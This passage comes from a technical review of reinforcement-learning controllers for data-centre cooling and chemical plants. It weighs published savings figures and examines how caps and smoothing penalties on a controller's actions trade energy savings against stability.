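Gamble and Gao report a larger saving for Google's data centres. When the system began controlling the cooling directly, it improved efficiency by 12% over a historical baseline from before AI control. Nine months later, the improvement was around 30%. They measure efficiency in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, so a hypothetical plant that needed 0.60 kW per ton before AI control would have needed about 0.53 at first and 0.42 nine months later.

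They acknowledged that the narrower operating range reduced energy savings, though they did not say by how much, and they expected to save more by widening the range later. No other developers stated as clearly that operating limits reduce savings.

The rise from 12% to 30% can't show how much wider limits help. Over roughly the same months, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the data. They do not say whether the operating range changed in that time. Their plan to widen it later suggests that it had not changed much, and if it stayed fixed, the figures contain no information about its effect. If it did widen, its effect can't be separated from that of the data, because both grew over time.

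Google's graph makes it harder to separate the effect of wider limits from that of more data. Each point averages performance over the previous twelve months, so if operators had widened a limit on a single day, the curve would have risen gradually over the following months, much as it would with steadily growing data. The weather also changed over the period shown, September to July, and one of Google's operators credited the system with learning to use winter conditions to make colder water.

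Google could have separated the effect of the wider range from the effect of continued learning by freezing the networks while it widened the range, or by fixing the range while the networks went on learning. It could also have alternated between a narrow and a wide range from day to day, as the Trane tests alternated between controllers. Such a test would have been easier for Google than for Trane because Google had several data centres.

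The 30% is also not comparable with BCOOLER's 9% and 13%, because BCOOLER was tested against tuned rules in the same weeks, while Google compared its system with a past period. Equipment, server load and operators' habits may all have changed since then, and the operators had learned some new practices from the earlier recommendation system.

### Capped fans and valves on a server floor

Reviews published in 2026 still describe live evidence as scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms, and *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real-world deployment. Many reported savings come from simulations. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), for example, reports savings of 3.08% and 4.09%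 from testing its policies in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a data centre.

An older test by Google researchers is more useful here because it explicitly capped the controller's movements. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) controlled the units that cool a large server floor by blowing air over pipes of chilled water. Each unit has a fan and a water valve. The existing PID loops adjusted each unit separately, while the learned controller planned the settings of all the units together every 30 seconds, using a simple linear model of how the floor responds.

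It kept each fan and valve within a range based on past operation, and limited how far each could move in one step, because large changes may wear out the hardware. The planner could not exceed this cap, since it chose each new setting as

new setting = old setting + Δ × tanh(z)

where Δ is the cap and z is a number the planner could choose freely. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the setting can never move by more than Δ. The planner then cut off anything outside the permitted range. With an invented cap of 2 percentage points, a fan at 50% would need at least ten minutes to reach 90%. Lazic and colleagues do not publish the real caps.

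The controller learned quickly despite the caps. It explored at random within them for three hours and then controlled the floor. The model trained on those three hours of data led to cheaper control than one trained on a week of records from the PID loops, which held 56 times as much data but little variation in the settings. When the researchers changed the target temperature, the floor reached the new target quickly and with little overshoot.

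Lazic and colleagues then compared one day of learned control with a week of PID control. The costs in the table come from the learned controller's objective, which squares each fan and valve setting, so the units have no everyday meaning.

| Chilled water entering the units | Server load | PID cost | Learned controller's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5°C or below | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
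| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| 20.5°C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The learned controller cost more to run than the PID loops when the water was cold and the load low, and did best at high load. BCOOLER, which ran a chiller plant, showed the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that the separate PID loops could leave some units nearly idle while others ran at full power, which wastes the most when there is a lot of heat to remove. A controller that coordinates all the units can spread the work among them, but in a chiller plant near capacity every machine is already busy.

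*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites this test as a rigorously documented cost reduction of 17.9%. That number matches the bottom row of the table, so it is a reduction in the controller's own objective. Cooling with the same controller cost 94% as much money as with the PID loops. A version that directly regulated the air in front of the servers cost 90.7% as much, from which the researchers who ran the test estimated a potential saving of about 9%. They add that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

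The test provides little evidence of how much the caps hurt performance, because the comparison used only the 74% or so of the data in which temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Settings seldom change in such periods, so caps on movement would rarely have had any effect. They would matter after a sudden change in load, but those periods are the most likely to be missing. The Trane analysis has a similar gap because it excludes the hours after each handover.

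### Airflow at Meta

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a longer deployment but gives less detail about the limits. Meta cools most of its data centres with outside air, and from 2021 a learned policy set the total airflow in a pilot region. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator because it considered learning on the live system too risky. Over a couple of years and in varied weather, the policy cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average.

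The controller chose only one setpoint, and the building management system still controlled temperature and humidity within a fixed envelope. This made it far more restricted than BCOOLER, which chose twelve quantities. Operators could follow the new controller's choices on a single graph, and Meta published one that plots a week of the policy's airflow against the old rule's. Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification, but gives no cap on how far the airflow could change in one step.

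If fan power rises with the cube of airflow, a steady cut of about 7% in airflow is enough to save 20% of the energy (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). A narrow band around the old rule's value, say 10% either way, could therefore have allowed a saving of this size. In a plant where energy use varies less steeply with the setting, the same band might exclude most of the possible saving.

The comparison is hard to judge. Meta does not say whether it alternated the policy with the old rule or estimated what the old rule would have used. It reports the 20% saving for "one of the pilot regions" and gives no results for any others. The saving applies only to supply fans, not to cooling as a whole.

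### More units, one stage at a time

The operator of a commercial data centre in China instead restricted a learned controller to some of the equipment. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in two server rooms that served a large video-sharing website. Four of the researchers work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research and supported the tests. The controller learned entirely from past records, without a simulator or experiments on the plant.

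At first the operator let the learned controller set the fans and valves of four air-cooling units in each room, while PID loops ran the rest. When the results looked good, the operator extended this to six units and then to all of them, eleven in Room A and ten in Room B. Zhan and colleagues measured the cooling units' energy use as a share of the servers' energy use.

| Units under learned control | Dates in 2024 | Improvement on PID, Room A | Improvement on PID, Room B |
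|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 7 to 9 May | 15 to 18% | 14% |
| Six | 23 to 29 September | 16% | 16% |
| All | 11 to 12 November (A), 30 October to 1 November (B) | 21% | 20% |

The improvement grew as the restriction loosened, as one would expect if the restriction reduced savings. But the tests also ran on different dates, and water temperatures and server use may have changed between May and November. The PID figures come from 5 and 6 May, and the percentages for September and November match a comparison with 6 May alone, when PID control ran for seven and a half hours.

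In a more convincing set of runs, the researchers varied the number of units under learned control from one to all, always in the same three-hour periods of the morning or afternoon, and efficiency rose with the number of units. Of these live tests, this one comes closest to measuring how much a restriction on the controller reduces efficiency. But the runs covered only seven mornings in Room A and seven mornings and afternoons in Room B, and the load could not have been the same in all of them.

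The restriction still helped operators because, with four units under learned control, most of the room behaved in the familiar way and the remaining loops could make up for a mistake. The first stage already delivered most of the eventual saving, at least on the published dates, so an operator could reasonably stop there for some months.

Zhan and colleagues also smoothed the controller's movements by setting each fan or valve to the average of the policy's current output and its previous four, taken at five-minute intervals. If the policy raises its output for a fan from 40 to 50% and keeps it there, the fan goes to 42, 44, 46, 48 and then 50%, which it reaches twenty minutes after the first move. If the output keeps alternating between 40 and 50%, the fan eventually alternates between 44 and 46%.

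The averaging also limits how fast fans and valves can move. Each new average differs from the last by a fifth of the gap between the newest output and the one that drops out. Since both outputs lie between 0 and 100%, no fan or valve can move by more than 20 percentage points in five minutes. An operator could work out this limit without knowing anything about the policy.

But the averaging also slows the controller's response. When a rack of servers suddenly heats up, only a fifth of the policy's correction reaches the fan at once. This did not seem to cause trouble in the one case the researchers show, where a rack's load fell and rose sharply. The unit under the learned policy adjusted promptly, while a neighbouring unit under PID control left its fan speed unchanged. The researchers never ran the policy without the averaging, so how the averaging affects energy use or temperature is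 unknown.

Even with smoothing, the learned policy ran the fans differently from the PID control it replaced. In two-day recordings from Room B, several fans under PID control stayed at almost the same speed for long periods, apart from a short burst of drastic changes. Under the learned policy, recorded more than six weeks later, all four fans changed speed continually, with no such burst. An operator used to steady fan speeds might take the continual changes for a fault.

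The abstract reports savings of 14 to 21% "in the DC cooling system", but the measure covers only the cooling units in the room, which drew about 25 kW in Room A for 550 kW of servers. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly more, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the water reaching the units stayed steady, but they did not measure the chillers' power.

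### Varying a penalty on real equipment

Because the production data centre could not tolerate overheating, the researchers built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where they were free to vary the controller. One of the things they varied was the penalty for warm air in the aisle from which the servers draw their air. For each temperature sensor, the reward subtracts a weight times

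ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

where T is the measured temperature and ρ the threshold. In the production rooms, where ρ was 25°C, the expression would be about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. The controller therefore has a reason to back away before it reaches the threshold, and a growing one once it has passed it.

The researchers trained three policies with different weights and ran each for six hours at a low and a high server load, with the threshold at 22°C. The table gives the cooling unit's energy use as a percentage of the servers'.

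| Weight on temperature | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 29.66% | 26.89% |
| 5 times the default | 29.37% | 27.50% |
| 10 times the default | 30.95% | 26.05% |

All three policies stayed below the threshold. Multiplying the weight by ten raised energy use by 4% at low load and lowered it by 3% at high load, so the larger weight did not consistently raise energy use. The researchers take this as evidence that their reward needs little tuning. But the runs lasted only six hours, so noise could hide a real increase of a few per cent, and the result comes from one cooling unit in a small room.

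Another setting did affect energy use. Training penalises the policy for departing from the actions in the historical records, and a constant, α, sets how much weight predicted savings get against that penalty. Zhan and colleagues tried values from 2.5 to 10 and deployed the version that performed best. They observed that raising α within reason improved energy savings to some degree, but did not give figures for each value. Operators can more easily recognise a policy that stays close to past practice, so this is a direct, if unquantified, sign that keeping a policy familiar reduces savings.

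## Simulation studies that vary the limits

In a simulator, researchers can test the same controller with and without a cap, in the same weather and under the same load, a comparison the live tests lacked. They can do this without overheating servers or wasting product if the uncapped version performs badly. They can also repeat a test many times, which matters because a learned controller may perform well in one run and badly in the next. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for comparing controllers, includes an extraction column, which moves a dissolved substance from one stream to another. Over 100 runs, one RL algorithm stayed close to its target, but in some runs it moved the gas flow aggressively, and its results varied more than those of the best learned controller.

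Few simulation studies vary one limit while holding everything else fixed, and some don't report the controller's movements at all. Zhang, Lin and Yang (2025), in *Optimal Control of a Data Center Chilled Water Plant with Deep Q-Network*, report that an RL controller saved 15.4% of the energy in a simulated plant. Each hour, it could set the condenser-water pumps and cooling towers to any frequency from 25 to 49 Hz, in steps of 3 Hz, with no limit on the change from the previous setting. They do not report how often or how far the controller changed these settings. Their baseline was easy to beat because it ran this equipment at a constant 50 Hz.

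### Ways to smooth a controller's actions

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes:

r′ₜ = rₜ − λ × |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the original reward, aₜ is the current action, aₜ₋₁ is the previous action, and λ sets the weight of the movement penalty. Some researchers square the change instead, which penalizes one large movement more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

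Suppose a chiller's setpoint is 44°F, and each degree of increase, up to 48°F, would save 0.75 kW. At 48°F the plant would save 3 kW, or 0.25 kWh every five minutes. The table compares three plans over the next 20 minutes, with λ = 0.1. All figures are invented.

| Plan | Energy saved | Penalty on the change | Net | Penalty on the squared change | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 44°F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
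| Jump to 48°F at once | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 | −0.60 |
| Rise by 1°F every five minutes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

With the plain penalty, the controller would still jump, because the total penalty for a 4°F rise is the same in one step as in four. The plain penalty discourages moving back and forth, but only the squared penalty is lower for a gradual rise than for a jump.

Neither version can distinguish a steady rise from an oscillation, because 42, 44, 46, 48 and 44, 46, 44, 46 both move by 2°F at every step. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) also tests penalties on changes in the rate of movement. Its second-order penalty squares aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, which is zero for the steady rise and ±4 for the oscillation. Its third-order penalty applies to changes in acceleration. The paper reports that smoother control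 cut equipment switching by 60% in a simulated two-zone building, but gives no energy figures for that test. On four standard simulated control tasks, the third-order penalty gave the smoothest actions but lowered the average score by about 30% on two of them.

A cap on movement is stricter than a penalty, because the controller cannot exceed it however large the saving. Designers can build the cap into the list of actions. In *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a simulation of data centres, the controller can only lower the cooling setpoint by 1°C, hold it or raise it by 1°C, within a range such as 18 to 27°C. BCOOLER has a similar cap and no penalty on movement.

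Another approach changes the policy itself so that similar states lead to similar actions. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the training objective:

J′ = J − λ_T × ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S × ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

J is the usual objective and π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s. The first penalty compares the actions for two successive states. The second compares the action for a state with the action for s̄ₜ, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. The second penalty matters when sensor readings fluctuate. If a policy chose a setpoint of 47°F whenever the supply water read below 45.0°F and 44°F otherwise, a reading that wavered between 44.9 and 45.1°F would move the setpoint by 3°F each time it crossed 45.0°F, although the water temperature had hardly changed.

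Mysore and colleagues developed the method for drones. An earlier controller followed the pilot's commands decently in simulation, but on the real drone its motor signals oscillated, which could overheat the motors. The smoothed controller used almost 80% less power. Smoothing slightly lowered the reward on some simulated tasks because the controllers reached their goals more slowly.

The noise term can reduce performance because it restrains the policy's response to every small difference between states, including those that call for action. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the term for successive states and raises its weight gradually, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. In simulation, this gave smoother actions and a higher average return than no smoothing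 in all ten combinations of task and algorithm, though the gain in return ranged from almost nothing to more than double. The paper also cites findings that a penalty in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are rare. This matters less in a cooling plant, where energy use can be measured every few minutes.

Designers can also apply the penalty after training, when the controller chooses each action. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) does this for the start-up of a simulated polymer reactor and for grade changes on a simulated paper machine. An engineer could then vary the penalty on movement without retraining, so any difference in the results would come from the penalty alone. FKDPP penalizes differences between versions of a policy, not between successive actions, so it doesn't belong with these methods.

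### Ten controllers in a simulated office

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest comparison of penalties. The researchers simulated a seven-zone office in Hebei, China, using data from the real building. Every five minutes, the controller set a fan in each zone to off, low, medium or high. They tested ten controllers with no penalty, with a linear penalty on the change in fan mode, and with a logarithmic penalty, which grows more slowly for large changes. They repeated each test with three random seeds.

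The table shows five of the ten. Discomfort is the predicted share of occupants dissatisfied with the temperature. The movement score is the sum of the squared changes in fan mode. Each cell gives the result without a penalty, then with the linear penalty.

| Controller | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort | Movement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive control | 156.8 → 171.1 (+9%) | 13.5 → 16.0% | 10.4 → 4.4 |
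| DQN | 155.8 → 164.6 (+6%) | 13.2 → 15.0% | 9.9 → 5.0 |
| PPO | 154.8 → 159.7 (+3%) | 12.4 → 13.6% | 9.8 → 4.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 149.4 → 155.0 (+4%) | 9.9 → 12.8% | 8.4 → 4.2 |
| CAL, the researchers' own | 138.0 → 137.6 (0%) | 7.1 → 7.2% | 6.9 → 2.1 |

The linear penalty cut every controller's movement score by 49 to 69%. Nine of the controllers used 3 to 9% more energy, and eight of those nine also left occupants less comfortable. With only three seeds, several of these increases could individually be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all nine. The logarithmic penalty generally raised energy use less and reduced movement less.

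With smoothing, CAL's energy use barely changed, while the other nine controllers used more. CAL predicts how the building would behave if every fan stayed at its current setting, then judges each alternative against that prediction. Many of the movements it made without a penalty probably gained very little, so it could give them up without using much more energy. Yang and colleagues argue that smoothing itself saves energy by reducing temperature overshoot, but these results don't support that.

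The penalty also inflates CAL's main result, an energy saving of 11.2% over the best rival. That figure compares controllers trained with the linear penalty, which had raised the rivals' energy use. CAL with the penalty saved about 8% compared with the best rival trained without one.

The movement score is hard for an operator to interpret. A fan that goes from off to high adds 9, and a fan that moves by one mode adds 1. If the published scores are averages per decision, as the definition suggests, a score of 4 could mean four fans changing by one mode every five minutes, which is still frequent movement. Yang and colleagues do not count how often fans started or stopped.

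### A cap on changes in a supercomputer's cooling

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* isolates the effect of a cap more cleanly, though its controller is a conventional optimiser rather than a learned one. The study models the water cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every ten minutes of 2023, the optimiser chose the water's flow and supply temperature to minimise the energy used by the pumps and cooling-tower fans. It had to keep the returning water at or below 42°C, which is 3°C under the equipment limit.

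One version could choose any setting within the permitted ranges. The other could change the flow by at most 50 kg/s and the temperature by at most 1°C per step, unless the equipment immediately needed more flow to stay safe.

| | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved against existing operation | 30.1% | 27.8% |
| Largest change in flow in one step | 189 kg/s | 50 kg/s, apart from the safety exception |
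| Largest change in temperature in one step | 4.4°C | 1°C |
| Ten-minute intervals above 42°C | 0 | 9 of 47,186 |
| Highest return temperature | 41.9°C | 42.9°C |

The cap therefore reduced the savings by about 8%. The gap stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points when the researchers changed their assumption about how steeply pump power rises with flow.

The nine breaches are also a small but real drawback of the cap. The researchers attribute them to the pumps, which were already at full capacity. But the uncapped version had the same pumps and no breaches, presumably because it could lower the supply temperature faster. The safety exception could not help because it covered only the flow. Anyone adding a cap to a live controller should check that its emergency exceptions cover every setting that might be needed.

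The study measures the energy savings lost to the cap but not the cap's benefits. Its model assumes that the water settles immediately after every change, so abrupt moves never cause the pressure surges or oscillations that a cap would prevent. The study also tests only one size of cap and applies it to flow and temperature together, so its results don't show which limit reduced savings more or whether halving the cap would double the loss.

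### The same charge for starts, with opposite results

Designers can use the reward to discourage a controller from starting chillers often, which a cap on how far a setting moves doesn't prevent. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a simulated case from an Australian university, applies a mild penalty for starts and a large one for failing to meet the cooling demand or the temperature bounds.

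Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, assigned a cost to each start of a simulated home heat pump. They divided the price of a compressor, about €2,000, by its rated life of 150,000 starts, which gives €0.0133 per start. They trained two standard RL algorithms, SAC and PPO, on the same reward, which also included electricity cost and discomfort, and tested them on a more detailed simulator for two 14-day periods.

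| | Starts per day, coldest period | Starts per day, typical period |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 1.07 | 1.50 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 4.29 | 2.64 |

With a penalty on compressor starts, PPO started the compressor more often than before, while SAC left it running all the time at varying power. The researchers attribute the difference to SAC's training, which rewards varied actions and so steers it away from running the compressor fully on or fully off. They do not report repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be chance. They also tried only one penalty size, so the study can't show how much extra energy it takes to avoid each start.

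SAC's result depends on running the compressor at a lower capacity than a real machine could. The simulation counts the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of its capacity, and SAC sometimes ran it at under 1%. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that real variable-speed compressors have a minimum of about 10 to 20%, below which this controller would have had to stop the compressor and start it again.

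The cost is also higher than the summary suggests. In the coldest period, SAC cut discomfort by 91% and raised costs by 11.5%, but in the typical period it cut discomfort by a third and raised costs by 53%. The researchers calculate that the savings from reduced wear cover the cost of the extra electricity. However, their table lists under 4 kWh for two weeks of midwinter heating, which is plausible only if the figure is per square metre of floor. In that case, the extra electricity for the whole house would cost far more than the reduced wear would save.

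### From the simulator to the plant

These studies suggest that limiting how far settings can move need not sacrifice much of the savings, but they are weaker evidence of how much a particular plant would lose. The simulated loss could be too high. In the Frontier study, the same equations choose the settings and calculate the savings, so every large move that the cap rules out would have saved exactly what the optimiser expected. In a real plant, the model is wrong in places, and some of those savings would never appear.

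The simulations could also underestimate the performance lost to the limits, because they tend to leave out the moments when a slow controller does harm. The Frontier data cover about 90% of the year's ten-minute intervals. The researchers removed sensor faults, maintenance shutdowns and physically impossible readings, which is reasonable for checking a model, but a live controller has to do something during those intervals.

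Smoothing methods address random sensor noise but not drift. A policy that responds similarly to similar readings will follow a slowly drifting thermometer as closely as an accurate one. A cap on setpoint changes helps when someone recalibrates the thermometer and the reading suddenly drops by 2°F, because the setpoint then moves in stages and an operator has time to notice. None of the three studies measured this benefit.

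Equipment also changes, but Yang and colleagues keep CAL's model of the building fixed while the controller learns, and leave adapting it to changed equipment for later work. If a coil became dirty, CAL would mispredict what happens when the fans hold still, and might no longer absorb the penalty without loss. For chemical plants, Durkin and colleagues describe building a realistic simulator as a major challenge in itself, which may help explain why studies that vary a rate limit on a simulated distillation column are so hard to find.

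A good study would train the same controller with no cap and with caps of several sizes, perhaps 1, 2 and 4°F per step for a chiller's setpoint. It would repeat each training at least ten times and run every policy through the same year of weather and load. It would then repeat the year with a thermometer that reads 2°F high, with gaps in the data and with a dirty heat exchanger. The table shows how much of this the three studies reported.

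| What to report | Office | Supercomputer | Heat pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results without the restraint | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several strengths of the same restraint | No, two forms with one weight each | No, one cap | No, one price |
| Repeated training | Three seeds | Not applicable | Not reported |
| Energy used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and size of breaches | Average discomfort only | Number and highest temperature | Total discomfort only |
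| Starts and stops of equipment | No | No | Yes |
| Faulty sensors, missing data or worn equipment | No | No | No |

Engineers could use such results to rule out caps that are plainly too tight before running tests on a plant. A live trial could then compare two or three settings on alternate days within a few months.

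## Four years at the ENEOS column without a comparison group

A simulator can't show whether a learned controller will keep working for years while the weather, the raw material and the equipment change. Among the deployments that Yokogawa and Google's engineers describe, the butadiene column at Yokkaichi has the longest published record of operation. FKDPP first moved the column's two valves on its own in January 2022, and in 2026 a manager at the plant's owner reported that it was still in routine use. The Trane tests alternated BCOOLER with the SOO, but the companies at Yokkaichi did not alternate FKDPP with manual control, so every result compares the column with its own past.

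### Thirty-five days before a shutdown

After the six-month trial in which operators entered its settings by hand, FKDPP controlled the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reported that no operator took over and that the column made no off-spec product, meaning butadiene that fails its quality standard. Yokogawa's 2022 press release described the test as needing "basically, no human intervention", which leaves room for small exceptions.

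Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the run ended because the column shut down for annual maintenance. For the test to succeed, the AI had to have full control of the column for at least 30 days before that shutdown. If those days had to be consecutive, a single takeover in the second or third week would have failed the test, so staff had a reason to leave the controller running when they might otherwise have stepped in.

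The record on product quality is also weaker than it sounds, because the column had already been working well. Hasegawa writes that it had made on-spec product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets, and that quality during the test equalled that of an average period of normal operation. If upsets under manual control had spoiled some product once every 60 days on average, at random times, a controller no better than the operators would have had a 56% chance of running for 35 days without such an upset. Its chance of doing so for a whole year would have been about 0.2%, so the year after the shutdown was a much harder test than the widely reported 35 days.

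### A restart, and two accounts of the model

FKDPP resumed control after the shutdown and ran the column for almost a year. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt it. They reported stable operation and high product quality throughout, although the outdoor temperature had varied by about 40°C between winter and summer. Control Global adds that the feed's composition changed daily. Running through these changes for almost a year is good evidence that the controller can cope with the ordinary range of disturbances.

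The accounts differ on which controller did this. Yokogawa's 2023 press release lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model" could stay in use even after modifications to the plant during the shutdown, and in it FKDPP's co-developer Matsubara takes this as a sign of the model's robustness. Yokogawa's customer story instead describes a revised version that began operating in April 2022. Yokogawa developed it from data on the first version, and it was meant to be more stable.

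If the same policy stayed in use, it worked on a plant that differed from the one it was trained for, which would be useful to know because maintenance changes every plant. If Yokogawa revised the policy, the revision may have helped it fit the modified plant, so the year is no evidence of how the old policy would have performed. The 35 days and the year would then be records of two different policies and could not count as one long run.

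Both statements could be true if "the same model" means the same algorithm, inputs and aims, with some details adjusted. The 2023 release could also mean a later shutdown, but it mentions only the one after the 35 days. The customer story is more convincing on whether a revision took place, because it gives a month, a purpose and the information Yokogawa used, and a vendor has little reason to invent a revision that weakens its own claim of robustness. Donepudi and colleagues support the release's version, writing that the model resumed without retraining, but they work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary and may be repeating the press release.

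Control Global reports more than four years of routine operation, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, "without model-related problems". The plant's staff had told Yokogawa that they were building another model, so the four years may cover one policy or several. The length of service also depends on the starting point. In December 2025, Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa told Chemical Processing that the plant had used the system for close to three years, presumably counting from formal adoption. A dated list of versions would settle most of these questions and show how often operators have had to get used to a new version.

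### What the 40% measures

The 2022 press release claimed energy savings from the 35-day test but gave no figure. The 2023 release reported a 40% reduction in steam use and CO₂ emissions compared with manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be only part of the steam the column used. To illustrate with invented figures, if the column used 50 units of steam and 20 of them went to maintaining the level, a 40% cut in those 20 would save 8 units, or 16% of the column's steam.

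The later accounts omit the footnote's wording. Yokogawa's customer story gives a 40% reduction in "steam usage", Control Global gives about 40% less steam than manual control, and Gopalakrishnan speaks of "almost up to" a 40% cut in CO₂. He adds that the customer calculated and approved the figure. ENEOS Materials pays for the steam, so it should know how much it uses, but none of these accounts gives the amount in tonnes or the dates of the baseline period.

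The dates matter because, as Hasegawa writes, the supply of waste heat varies. Suppose the column needs 100 units of heat and gets 50 from waste heat and 50 from steam. If the supply of waste heat rises to 70 units, the column needs only 30 units of steam, a 40% cut. This would have happened under manual control too, provided that the operators used the extra heat. A better controller could plausibly save as much by raising the share of heat that comes from waste from 50% to 70%, without reducing the total heat.

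Hasegawa writes that ENEOS Materials wanted a column "driven primarily by recovered waste energy". The share of heat from waste energy before and after the project would show whether the company achieved this, and would be easier to interpret than a percentage of the steam.

If the baseline comes from before the maintenance shutdown, the comparison also includes the effect of whatever the engineers cleaned or modified. A clean heat exchanger, for example, passes on more waste heat regardless of what controls the valves. Butadiene output may also have changed. Luo and colleagues dealt with such differences at the Trane sites by comparing only hours with similar weather and load. The companies at Yokkaichi could do the same with old records, grouped by outdoor temperature, feed rate and available waste heat.

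These doubts are more about the size of the saving than about whether there was one. A 40% cut is large, and plant staff still describe the saving as real. But other columns would probably gain less. Sakura, the ENEOS Materials manager, said that his team looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions and where automation could have a meaningful effect on energy use.

### A level within 5%

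The plant's staff told Yokogawa that they use a model that "operates in the plus/minus 5% range for the target level". This is the only published figure on how steadily FKDPP runs the column. It could describe how far the level moves from the target, or a band that the engineers built into the controller's objective. The staff also do not say what the 5% is a percentage of. If the target were 50% of the measured range, 5% of the range would allow levels from 45 to 55%, while 5% of the target would allow only 47.5 to 52.5%.

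The accounts don't report how closely operators held the level by hand, so the figure can't show that FKDPP does better. But operators who know that the level normally stays between 45 and 55% can tell from a reading of 57% that something has changed, even if they don't know why the controller made its last move.

The staff would like to narrow the band to about 2% either way, which they expect to reduce the operators' workload further. According to the 2023 release, the AI had already removed the need for manual inputs, so the remaining work is probably watching the level or dealing with the effects of its swings elsewhere in the plant.

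A narrower band may need more valve movement. If a disturbance shifts the level by half a percentage point a minute, the level takes ten minutes to go from the target to the edge of a 5-point band, but only four to reach the edge of a 2-point band. The controller has to respond sooner, and can let the level drift less while it uses a temporary surplus of waste heat. Extra heat also makes the level rise before it falls, as King explains, and that first rise could carry the level out of a narrow band. The staff hope to save more energy as well as steady the level. That is possible if the present controller is imperfect, but at some point the two aims will conflict, and operators may then see more valve movement even though the level is steadier.

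### Which measure kept the column stable

ENEOS Materials could have gone back to manual control at any time in those four years. It kept the controller through several shutdowns and has looked for other processes to use it on, which is better evidence that the controller is useful than any statement in a press release. The evidence of how well it runs is still incomplete, because the phrase "without model-related problems" doesn't cover failures of sensors, valves or communications, which would also interrupt the AI. The accounts also don't report how much of the time FKDPP was in control during routine use. If it were available 95% of the time, operators would have to run the valves by hand for about 18 days a year.

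The record also can't show how much each measure meant to keep the controller predictable contributed, because the column began using the learned policy, the rule-based limits and the engineers' checks at the same time. It also gained automatic control that can adjust both valves at any time, which is an advantage in itself. The table gives three explanations, any of which would produce a stable column.

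| Explanation | How often the limits would be active | Likely effect of looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely asks for a large move | Rarely | Little change |
| The policy often asks for too much, and the limits hold it back | Often | A less stable column |
| The limits block useful moves as well as harmful ones | Often | More savings, with the column still stable |

Control Global names the rule-based limits but does not report how often they were active. The plant could probably find out, since the equipment for the 2022 test included data-logging software. If a limit had been active in only 1% of decisions, there would be little reason to study it further. If it had been active in 30%, the log alone would not show whether the second or the third explanation was correct, because the limits would be active equally often under both.

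The engineers would have to change a limit to tell them apart. They could let a valve open slightly further in alternate weeks, with the interlocks unchanged, and compare steam use and the level in similar weather. Comparing the controller with manual control would be harder, because operators would have to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. It would be safer to try a tighter limit first. If steam use stayed the same, operators could have a narrower range of movements to watch for.

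The source for the later years is also the least independent, since Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's own conference and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. As a customer who has to run the column, Sakura is somewhat more credible, but a speaker at such an event is unlikely to dwell on the days when the controller was switched off.

### Several controllers at a Saudi gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had installed several FKDPP controllers at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. They run the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. Such a unit absorbs the acid gases in an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive them off so the solution can be reused. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), the controllers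 act on the process directly, as the one at Yokkaichi does.

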